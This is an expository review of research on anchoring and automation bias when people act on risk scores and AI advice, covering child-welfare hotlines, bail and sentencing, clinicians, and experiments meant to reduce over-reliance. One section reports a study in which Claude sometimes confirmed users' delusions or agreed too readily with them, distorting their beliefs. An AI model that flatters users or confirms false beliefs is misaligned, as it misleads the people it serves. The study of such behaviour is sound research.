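In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave its child-welfare hotline a tool that scores each report of suspected abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. The tool uses a family's records with public agencies to predict whether the authorities will remove a child from the home or receive another report. Hotline workers see the score and decide whether to investigate. If the score for removal was 18 or more, the tool displayed a flag, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without investigating.

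*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the decisions that followed. A second paper with the same title (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) reanalysed them with a somewhat different sample and better statistical controls. In the reanalysis, the correlation between the score and the share of reports that workers investigated was 0.98 after the tool's introduction. The correlation was already 0.90 before the introduction, when no worker could see a score, because workers and the tool were responding to many of the same facts. The later correlation therefore does not by itself show that the score strongly influenced workers.

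A correlation measures how consistently investigations rise with the score, not how steeply, and they rose more steeply after the tool was introduced. Before the introduction, workers investigated 65 percent of the reports that would have qualified for a flag. Afterwards, they investigated 77 percent. For other reports, the rate fell from 61 to 49 percent. The gap between the two groups grew from 4 points to 28, and a comparison of 2015 with early 2016 showed no such trend before the introduction. The tool therefore almost certainly influenced decisions, but anchoring is only one possible reason. Workers may also have wanted to avoid the effort of asking a supervisor for approval, or they may have treated a high score as a good reason to investigate, which it is. The share of investigations that led to services for the family also rose, from 14 to 17 percent, so the change doesn't look like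 a mistake.

The tool also displayed some wrong scores because a fault made database queries return zeros for parts of a family's history. The researchers later calculated the correct scores. In the 2020 analysis, among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher and around 30 percent of the rest. More than half of the investigated families with underestimated scores received services, compared with 15 percent of the other investigated families. Workers had evidently noticed something the displayed score left out. They had heard the call, they could look up the family's real records, and many had learned the job before the tool existed.

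These overrides are strong evidence that people don't adopt whatever score they see, but weaker evidence that the score doesn't partly shift their judgment. For example, if workers would have investigated 75 percent of the underestimated reports without seeing a score, then the low scores reduced the investigation rate by 15 percentage points, even though workers still investigated these reports twice as often as the others.

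Anchoring may have occurred even though workers investigated reports that should have had a flag at about the same rate whatever score they saw, including when the removal score was more than 12 points too low. Fogliato and colleagues found that the fault did not affect families at random. Among investigated families with the same correct score, those with an underestimated score had about 2.8 times the odds of receiving services or having an earlier case reopened, so they were probably in more danger than even the correct score indicated. That extra danger could have raised the investigation rate by as much as the low scores reduced it, which would completely hide an anchoring effect.

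The evidence on scores that were too high is thinner. De-Arteaga and colleagues reported that workers investigated 66 percent of flagged reports overall and 57 percent of those with a mistaken flag, which suggests that they caught some of the mistakes. But the reanalysis had only 41 reports with a mistaken flag, so the 57 percent rate has a margin of error of about 15 points. It also suggests that workers followed some of the mistaken flags. A mistaken flag and its inflated score multiplied the odds of an investigation by about 2.4 compared with similar reports, although this result missed the researchers' strict threshold for significance. The resulting investigations were less likely to lead to services. The researchers see a slight tendency toward automation bias, but reluctance to ask a supervisor for approval would have the same effect.

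Workers also investigated more of the high-risk reports that had lost their flag because of the fault. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the tool may have made workers pay more attention to family history in general. If so, the tool also influenced decisions in cases where it showed the wrong score, and comparing cases with right and wrong scores would miss that influence.

The county's Department of Human Services explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that the software now preselects an answer rather than only showing a flag. It selects "investigate" for certain high-risk reports and "don't investigate" for reports that score 12 or less when all the children are at least seven. Supervisors can change the preselected answer and regularly do.

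### Trials with a control group

Some later studies of similar tools chose at random which cases would have a score, which gave researchers a comparison group without one.

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran such a trial in a large Colorado county with 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers listened to each report, looked up the score if one was available, then discussed what to do. Children whose teams had access to scores went on to have 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. Their combined index of harm was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046), so the overall benefit is only just distinguishable from chance.

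The teams investigated about as many families as before and did not investigate more of the children with high scores, so they did not get this result by moving toward the score. Their notes suggest that they talked more about family structure and recent changes at home. The staff knew that the tool had no information about the current allegation. The score seems to have prompted them to look for what it had left out, which is the opposite of confirmatory search.

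*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial in Northampton County that randomised access to a risk score for 4,752 referrals of children over 14 months. Supervisors who saw the score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and provided more services to them, with little change for children at lower risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell. Some supervisors may still have given the score too much weight, but better outcomes are what one would expect if most of the shift toward the score came from supervisors relying on it for good reasons.

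*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studied a county whose software could display scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. (Vaithianathan leads the development of such tools.) Across about 130,000 observations, access to the score reduced investigations of low-risk cases and made no difference to high-risk ones. The effect was modest and faded over time. If seeing a score automatically pulled judgments toward it, the effect should have lasted as long as staff could see the score. Fading fits better with staff who gradually stopped paying attention to the tool, or who had learned what they could from it.

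The most detailed evidence on how staff use a risk score comes from recorded meetings in Douglas County, Colorado. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts covering 207 reports, some of which had a score. The county used a human-first workflow, telling teams to reach an initial view before opening the score. Only two decisions changed because of a score. In both, the team had been about to close a report but decided to look further into it because the score was high (16 in one case and 20 in the other).

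Teams often tried to guess the score before they opened it. When the score matched their judgment, they took it as support, and the researchers never saw anyone question such a score. When it didn't match, they usually explained it away. One team closed a report with a score of 19 because the family's problems "are from the past". Some of these explanations were good, since the tool did ignore the current report. But a team that raises this objection only against scores it dislikes is protecting its first answer. It may also be overrating the support it gets from scores that match its judgment, because the team and the tool both used the family's history.

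The Douglas County teams formed a view before seeing the score and hardly changed it afterward, while the teams in *Better Together?* saw the score before their discussion and decided differently as a result. This would fit with people anchoring on whatever comes first, but the two counties also differed in their staff and tools. The Douglas County evidence is also imprecise. Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between scores and decisions there, but their margin of error is wide enough that a score 10 points higher could still have raised the odds of an investigation by about 80 percent.

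### Judges and recommendations

In June 2011, Kentucky began recommending that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, a deposit the defendant must pay to leave jail. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* explains that Kentucky has used risk scores since 1976. The state kept calculating them the same way, so judges learned nothing new about the defendant from the recommendation.

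The recommendation still changed judges' decisions. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimates that it increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent for defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. This estimate accounts for judges having looked at the risk level in only about 80 percent of cases before the change. The clearest result is for people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges could easily tell without a tool that these defendants were low-risk, yet lenient decisions for them rose by about 15 percentage points.

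Albright's explanation is that judges who follow the recommendation can share the blame with whoever designed it if a released defendant commits a crime. This is plausible, and the paper's model tests it against the theory that recommendations improve judges' predictions, which would imply no effect here. But anchoring on the recommended decision would also have made judges more lenient. Comparing judges' decisions shortly before and after an election could help distinguish blame from anchoring, since only blame should matter more before the election.

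The American Constitution Society (2018) had earlier reported that reforms based on risk tools in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the tools. The recommendation's effect on bail therefore does not necessarily mean that fewer people went to jail.

An older study of sentencing in Maryland comes closer to a real-world anchoring experiment, although people calculated the recommendations by hand. In *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, Bushway, Owens and Piehl used calculation errors found in ten percent of the recommended sentences. These errors are unrelated to the defendant, so if sentences shift with them, the recommendation must have influenced the judge. They found that judges were more sensitive to recommendations, whether correct or not, for crimes that were rarer and more complicated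 to sentence. For property crimes, which judges see routinely, they found no evidence of influence.

The Maryland result suggests that experience with a particular kind of case helps, even though general experience did not protect the German judges who saw random sentencing demands. The Maryland judges also had better reason to shift toward the recommended sentence, because they presumably thought the calculation was correct. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues' summary of this research, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low for violent crimes but discounted those that were mistakenly high, whereas a simple anchor should pull judgments in both directions.

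### Clinicians

Evidence from routine medical practice is much weaker. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of automation bias from a simulation by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

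These effects are far larger than any in the child-welfare records, but the comparison isn't fair. The gap between right and wrong suggestions combines the help from the right ones with the harm from the wrong ones. Ten perfect suggestions had also given the readers a reason to trust the system, and no real patient depended on their answer.

In an experiment by Edström and colleagues that was closer to practice, twenty operators scanned the thyroids of the same five patients and recommended whether to take a biopsy, before and after seeing an AI's assessment. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, they were right 69.8 percent of the time before and 69.2 percent after. As with the COMPAS scores, the AI may still have influenced individual answers even though the average barely changed. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40 to 100 percent depending on who did the scan,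 because it could assess only the images the operator gave it. A clinician and an AI may therefore agree because the clinician's images influenced the AI's assessment.

The thyroid review recommends that hospitals record the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. Hospitals could then count switches in both directions, but only if clinicians decide before they see the AI's answer. A hospital that shows the AI's answer first would have to withhold it in some randomly chosen cases, as the child-welfare trials did.

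### One and a half million conversations

Chatbots produce far more records than courts do, but chatbot records are even harder to interpret. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and elsewhere, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They used AI models to rate each conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. About 1 in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion.

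The study covered only single conversations, so the researchers could not compare what users thought or did with what they would have thought or done without Claude. They therefore mostly measured the potential for harm, and looked for signs in the conversations that harm had occurred. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. In 0.018 percent, they appeared to have taken actions that did not fit their own values. Some had sent a message that Claude wrote and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

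Expressed regret is a poor way to find unnoticed influence, because a person has to notice the influence to regret it, and then come back and tell the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues make a similar point and conclude that their figures are probably a lower bound. That is likely but not certain, because at rates this low even a few false positives from the AI raters would noticeably inflate the count.

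The most common way Claude risked distorting users' beliefs was by agreeing too readily with what they already thought, which runs in the opposite direction from anchoring. Anchoring better describes the users who asked what to say to a partner and sent Claude's answer nearly word for word, although many of them may never have tried to form their own judgment. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Like the people who called a steering advisor helpful, they may not have noticed a problem, or they may have wanted someone else to decide.

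## Experiments that try to reduce the effect

Researchers have tried many ways to weaken anchoring, and each attempt tests a theory of what causes it. If people stop adjusting too soon, a warning or a reward should make them adjust further. If an anchor mainly brings supporting evidence to mind, looking for evidence against it should reduce the effect. If people can't notice the influence because they have no earlier answer of their own to compare with, recording one before they see the AI's answer should reveal it.

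A remedy for anchoring is easy to judge when the anchor is a random number from a wheel of fortune, because people should ignore the number entirely. But an AI's answer is often right, so a remedy that only makes people disagree with it more could make their judgments less accurate.

### Rejecting wrong advice without rejecting right advice

Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Its user accepts 76 of the 80 right answers and rejects 6 of the 20 wrong ones, so 82 of the user's final answers are right. A new rule then makes the user more sceptical. They now reject 10 of the wrong answers instead of 6, but they also reject 8 of the right answers instead of 4, so the total is still 82. If a study counted only the wrong answers the user accepted, that number would fall from 14 to 10 and the rule would appear to work.

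In general, for yes-or-no questions:

change in accuracy = share of wrong answers × rise in rejection of wrong answers − share of right answers × rise in rejection of right answers

In the example, this is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 5 = 0. For accuracy to improve with an AI that is right 80 percent of the time, the rejection rate for wrong answers has to rise more than four times as much as the rate for right ones. With an AI that is right 95 percent of the time, it has to rise more than 19 times as much. The same rule can therefore improve accuracy with a mediocre AI and reduce it with a good one. With more than two options, the ratio has to be even higher, because someone who rejects a wrong answer may choose another wrong one. A hospital might still accept some loss of accuracy if accepting a wrong answer does much more damage than rejecting a right one.

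### Warnings and rewards

In the forewarning experiment of 1996, students who knew about anchoring still gave estimates far above those of the control group. Epley and Gilovich (2005), in *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring*, proposed that warnings and financial incentives help only when people generate the anchor themselves, and their two experiments supported this. If they were right, neither would help much with an anchor that an AI provides.

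Later studies have not replicated the result for warnings. The original experiment had 48 participants. Smith and Norris repeated it with 599 people in three samples (*Forewarning Does Not Increase Adjustment From Self-Generated Anchors*). Their warning described an estate agent who relies too much on the price of the last house she assessed, and asked people not to make the same mistake. With self-generated anchors, the warning slightly increased adjustment in one sample, made no difference in another and reduced adjustment in the third. With provided anchors, it had no detectable effect. Röseler and colleagues also found no benefit from warnings with either kind of anchor in replications with 657 people.

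Like the 1996 warnings, these did not tell people how far to adjust. A notice that an AI tool's answer may influence the user would have the same weakness.

Large rewards have not eliminated anchoring either. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Biases*, raised the stakes a hundredfold, to more than a month's income, in experiments on anchoring and three other biases. The 1,236 students in Nairobi took 40 percent longer to respond when the stakes were very high, so they were evidently trying harder. Yet their performance improved only slightly or not at all, and the reward did not come close to removing the bias in any of the tasks. This is a problem for the resource-rational account, which predicts substantially less anchoring when errors cost much more.

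One reason extra effort may not help is that people don't know which way to adjust. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010) asked students to estimate the population of Colorado after seeing a figure of 10 million, and then asked whether their own estimate was probably too high or too low. Only 31 percent thought they had moved too little from the anchor, compared with 48 percent of students who had been told whether the answer was above or below 10 million.

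In another of their experiments, 249 students answered ten questions, some with the chance to win $100 for accuracy. The prize reduced anchoring only for students who knew which side of the anchor the answer was on. In a third experiment, 127 students could revise their estimates to improve their chance of winning a gift certificate. They moved 0.26 standard deviations further from absurd anchors and 0.07 back toward plausible ones, though the second result was only marginally significant.

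These results offer some support for the idea that people make an effort to adjust from anchors they are given, but they are less helpful for designing AI tools. A pathologist who has moved down from the AI's estimate of 70 to 55 doesn't know whether 55 is still too high or already too low. If paid for accuracy, they might move back up to 60. A system that could indicate which side of 70 the true value was on could give a better estimate instead.

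### Reasons against the anchor

Asking people to argue against an anchor has worked better. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) tested this on 60 car mechanics and dealers. An experimenter brought each of them a ten-year-old Opel with a dent and asked whether it was worth repairing. He told some that he thought the car should sell for 2,800 marks and others that it should sell for 5,000, and asked for their own estimate. Before half of them answered, he also said that a friend thought his figure was too low (or too high) and asked for arguments against the figure.

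| | After 5,000 marks | After 2,800 marks | Gap | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 3,563 | 2,520 | 1,043 | 0.47 |
| Reasons against the figure | 3,130 | 2,783 | 347 | 0.16 |

The gap shrank by two thirds, a large effect for such a simple question. But the experts who gave reasons had also heard about the friend's opinion, which might have moved their estimates on its own. Among experts who heard the high figure, those who gave more reasons tended to give lower estimates, as one would expect if the reasons mattered, but the correlation was weak. There was no reliable correlation among those who heard the low figure.

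It is also unclear whether the estimates became more accurate. An independent expert thought that a dealer would pay 3,300 marks for the car and sell it for 4,500. Giving reasons brought both groups' average estimates closer to 3,300, but it moved the average of the group that heard the high figure further from 4,500.

A second experiment suggests that arguing against an anchor adds an opposing influence more than it removes the anchor's own. Thirty-one students estimated the chance that Helmut Kohl would win the next German election and the chance that another politician would be nominated to run. They first compared each chance with 20 or 80 percent, which they believed was a random number. Some then listed three arguments that the event would happen, some listed three that it wouldn't, and some listed none. The arguments shifted estimates by about half a standard deviation in the direction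 argued, but the gap between estimates made after the low and high anchors did not reliably change. With 10 or 11 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate reduction in that gap.

If arguing against an anchor works by pushing estimates in the opposite direction, it can push them too far. Students who saw 80 percent and argued against the event gave lower estimates, on average, than students who listed no arguments, even though the high anchor should have raised their estimates. Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge that the technique can distort an initially accurate judgment. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes two other ways it might work, both of which carry the same risk. People may split the difference between the two possibilities, or become less certain and choose an answer near the middle. In either case, a pathologist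 who had correctly accepted an AI's figure of 70 would move away from it.

More recent results are less impressive. Wong (2024), in *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, asked 406 people to rate a supplier on a nine-point scale after seeing that it had previously scored 8 or 2 for cost. Giving two reasons why the old score was too high lowered the average new cost rating from 6.21 to 5.75, but giving reasons why it was too low made no reliable difference. People who first imagined the best and worst possible suppliers gave higher ratings after seeing the low score, but not lower ratings after seeing the high one.

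Wong recommends using the first technique for high anchors and the second for low ones. The evidence for this is weak, because the overall test did not show that either technique changed the anchoring effect on cost ratings (p = 0.16). Imagining the two extremes may simply have made people more generous. Someone using an AI would also have to know whether its answer was too high or too low before choosing a technique. Asking for one reason in each direction would avoid this problem, but none of these experiments tested that.

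### Making people think before they see the answer

Some AI tools use cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt people so that they think before accepting an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists or pause to consider another diagnosis.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021) ran the best-known test with AI advice, reported in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. When it was wrong, it failed to recognise that ingredient and suggested replacing another, so an attentive person could notice the omission.

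Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had one of three forcing functions: they had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or record their own answer first. Buçinca and colleagues reported how often people chose the right ingredient overall and when the AI was wrong. From these figures, one can calculate roughly how often they did so when it was right:

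| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing functions clearly helped people when the AI was wrong. People agreed with its mistakes 48 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent when they saw the suggestion immediately. But they also seem to have used its right answers less, and the AI was right on three quarters of the questions. The loss of about 5 points on those questions almost cancelled out the gain of 19 points on the questions it got wrong. Even with the forcing functions, people did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

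The three forcing functions did not differ reliably. If people mainly need their own answer for comparison, recording it first should have worked better than waiting, but the experiment might have been too small to detect a modest difference. The researchers also did not ask participants how much the AI had changed their answers, so we don't know from this experiment whether recording a first answer makes the influence easier to notice. The record does at least give a hospital or a court something to check later. Studies comparing human-first with AI-first workflows have also had mixed results for accuracy.

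Participants rated the forcing functions as more complex than immediate suggestions (2.95 compared with 2.64 out of 5). The more people trusted a system and wanted to use it, the worse they did when the AI was wrong. A company that chose the design users preferred could therefore choose the one that protected them least from the AI's mistakes.

Forcing functions look no more dependable in later work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric assessments of the risk of violence, in which three forcing functions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. They were especially ineffective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) describes functions called "read first", "highlight" and "formulate", which push people to consider their own view before relying on a language model. It also notes evidence that forcing functions can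 make automation bias worse. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* warns that too much interruption can increase mental load, worsen performance and reduce trust.

Forcing functions also don't give people any knowledge, so they seem most promising where people could catch the AI's mistakes if they looked, as with the missing ingredient.

### Second opinions

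A second opinion could weaken an AI's influence by giving people another answer to consider. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked 428 people to judge whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI that judged 15 of them correctly. Some participants also saw the judgment of another online worker, who had not seen the AI's answer.

People who saw these second opinions followed the AI's wrong answers less often, but they also rejected more of its right ones, and their accuracy did not reliably change. According to the researchers' statistical model, a typical person judging a typical review would follow a right AI answer about 87 percent of the time with no second opinion, and 67 to 73 percent of the time when the other worker disagreed with it. For a wrong AI answer, the rate fell from about 79 percent to between 49 and 59 percent.

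Many of the second opinions were poor, so they should not be expected to improve accuracy. In one group, the other workers agreed with the AI on only 30 percent of the reviews. The AI was right about three quarters of the reviews, so even if these workers had disagreed with it every time it was wrong, they could have been right about at most 55 percent. Participants who gave their opinions much weight were replacing the AI's advice with advice that was close to guessing. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how a doctor would use a competent colleague's opinion.

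A second experiment with 516 people produced a similar pattern, and accuracy fell in two of the four groups that saw second opinions. Whether the researchers attributed the opinion to a person or to another AI made little difference, which matters because asking a second AI is much cheaper than asking a colleague. But two AI systems may make the same mistakes, in which case their agreement would provide little reassurance.

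In a third experiment, 336 people saw a second opinion only if they requested it. Those who requested at least one relied less on wrong AI answers without rejecting more right ones, but only when the other workers usually agreed with the AI. Lu and colleagues compared them with similar people in the control group, but people who ask for another opinion may differ from others in ways that are hard to measure. Showing opinions only on request also avoided some of the extra time seen in the first experiment, where opinions appeared automatically and people spent longer on each review if the other workers often disagreed with the AI.

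### Explanations and evidence without a verdict

An AI could also explain its answer so that people can judge the reasons. *AI Watchdog* summarises research in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answers, even wrong ones. In five other studies, with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem without help.

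That condition is often not met for the judgments most vulnerable to anchoring. A crossword answer is easy to check once someone suggests it, but a pathologist checking an AI's estimate that 70 percent of the cells are tumour cells has to assess the cells, which is the original task. Marking the cells the AI has counted makes some of its errors easier to see, but the pathologist still has to look for cells it missed.

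Another option is to withhold the AI's conclusion and show only part of its solution. This should prevent people from anchoring on the conclusion, although they might still anchor on the evidence the AI selects. *AI Watchdog* describes research in which people relied less on wrong answers when they saw a partial solution than when they saw no explanation. Showing the complete solution worked even better, perhaps because mistakes are easier to find when all the steps are visible.

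For longer tasks, an AI can list its assumptions and intermediate goals and let people edit them. *AI Watchdog* reports that this helped people check and steer data analyses. It might have helped the analysts in Anthropic's experiment, because they would have seen the choice between yield per hectare and yield per operating cost as an explicit decision. However, if the list already contains the AI's preferred choice, that choice is also an anchor. Showing both options with neither selected would better test whether this kind of guided reflection reduces anchoring.

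### AI as a remedy for other anchors

An AI's answer can also compete with an anchor from another source. In *Overcoming Anchoring Bias* (Haag, Stingl and colleagues, 2023), 390 people estimated the market prices of six used cars from real German listings. In the first of two experiments, they could see the seller's asking price. Some also saw a traffic light that rated the fairness of this price by comparing it with an AI's predicted price: green for within 10 percent, yellow for within 20 percent, and red otherwise. Others saw a chart of how the car's features affected the predicted price, and some saw both.

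Haag and colleagues conclude that the traffic light reduced anchoring on unfair prices, with or without the chart, while the chart alone did not. Their figures give little evidence that the light moved estimates away from unfair prices. When the asking price was fair, people who saw the light gave estimates €1,917 closer to it than people without help, and those who also saw the chart were €2,659 closer. When the price was unfair, people with the light were €459 further from it than people without help, and those with both were €114 further. The last two differences are small compared with the margin of error and with the overpricing, which averaged about €4,170 across the two unfair prices.

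The green light therefore strengthened the influence of a good anchor, but the red light hardly weakened the influence of a bad one. The researchers' positive result comes from comparing the two effects. The comparison does show that people sensibly responded to the AI's assessment instead of moving toward every asking price alike.

People with any kind of AI help had average errors €325 to €475 smaller than people without it, but these differences were not statistically significant. The researchers also measured the errors against the AI's own predicted prices, which should have favoured the people who had its help.

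The second experiment left out the asking price. The chart then reduced the average error by €664, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). This is weak evidence that an AI can help by explaining what matters without giving an answer, at least when people see no other figure.

For half of the cars in each experiment, participants also saw an advertisement for garages priced at €60,000. The advertisement raised the average estimate from €9,419 to €10,419 when the car had no asking price, but made no detectable difference when it had one. Seeing a relevant number may therefore make people less susceptible to an irrelevant one. An AI's price estimate could have the same effect, but it would then be the number most likely to anchor them.
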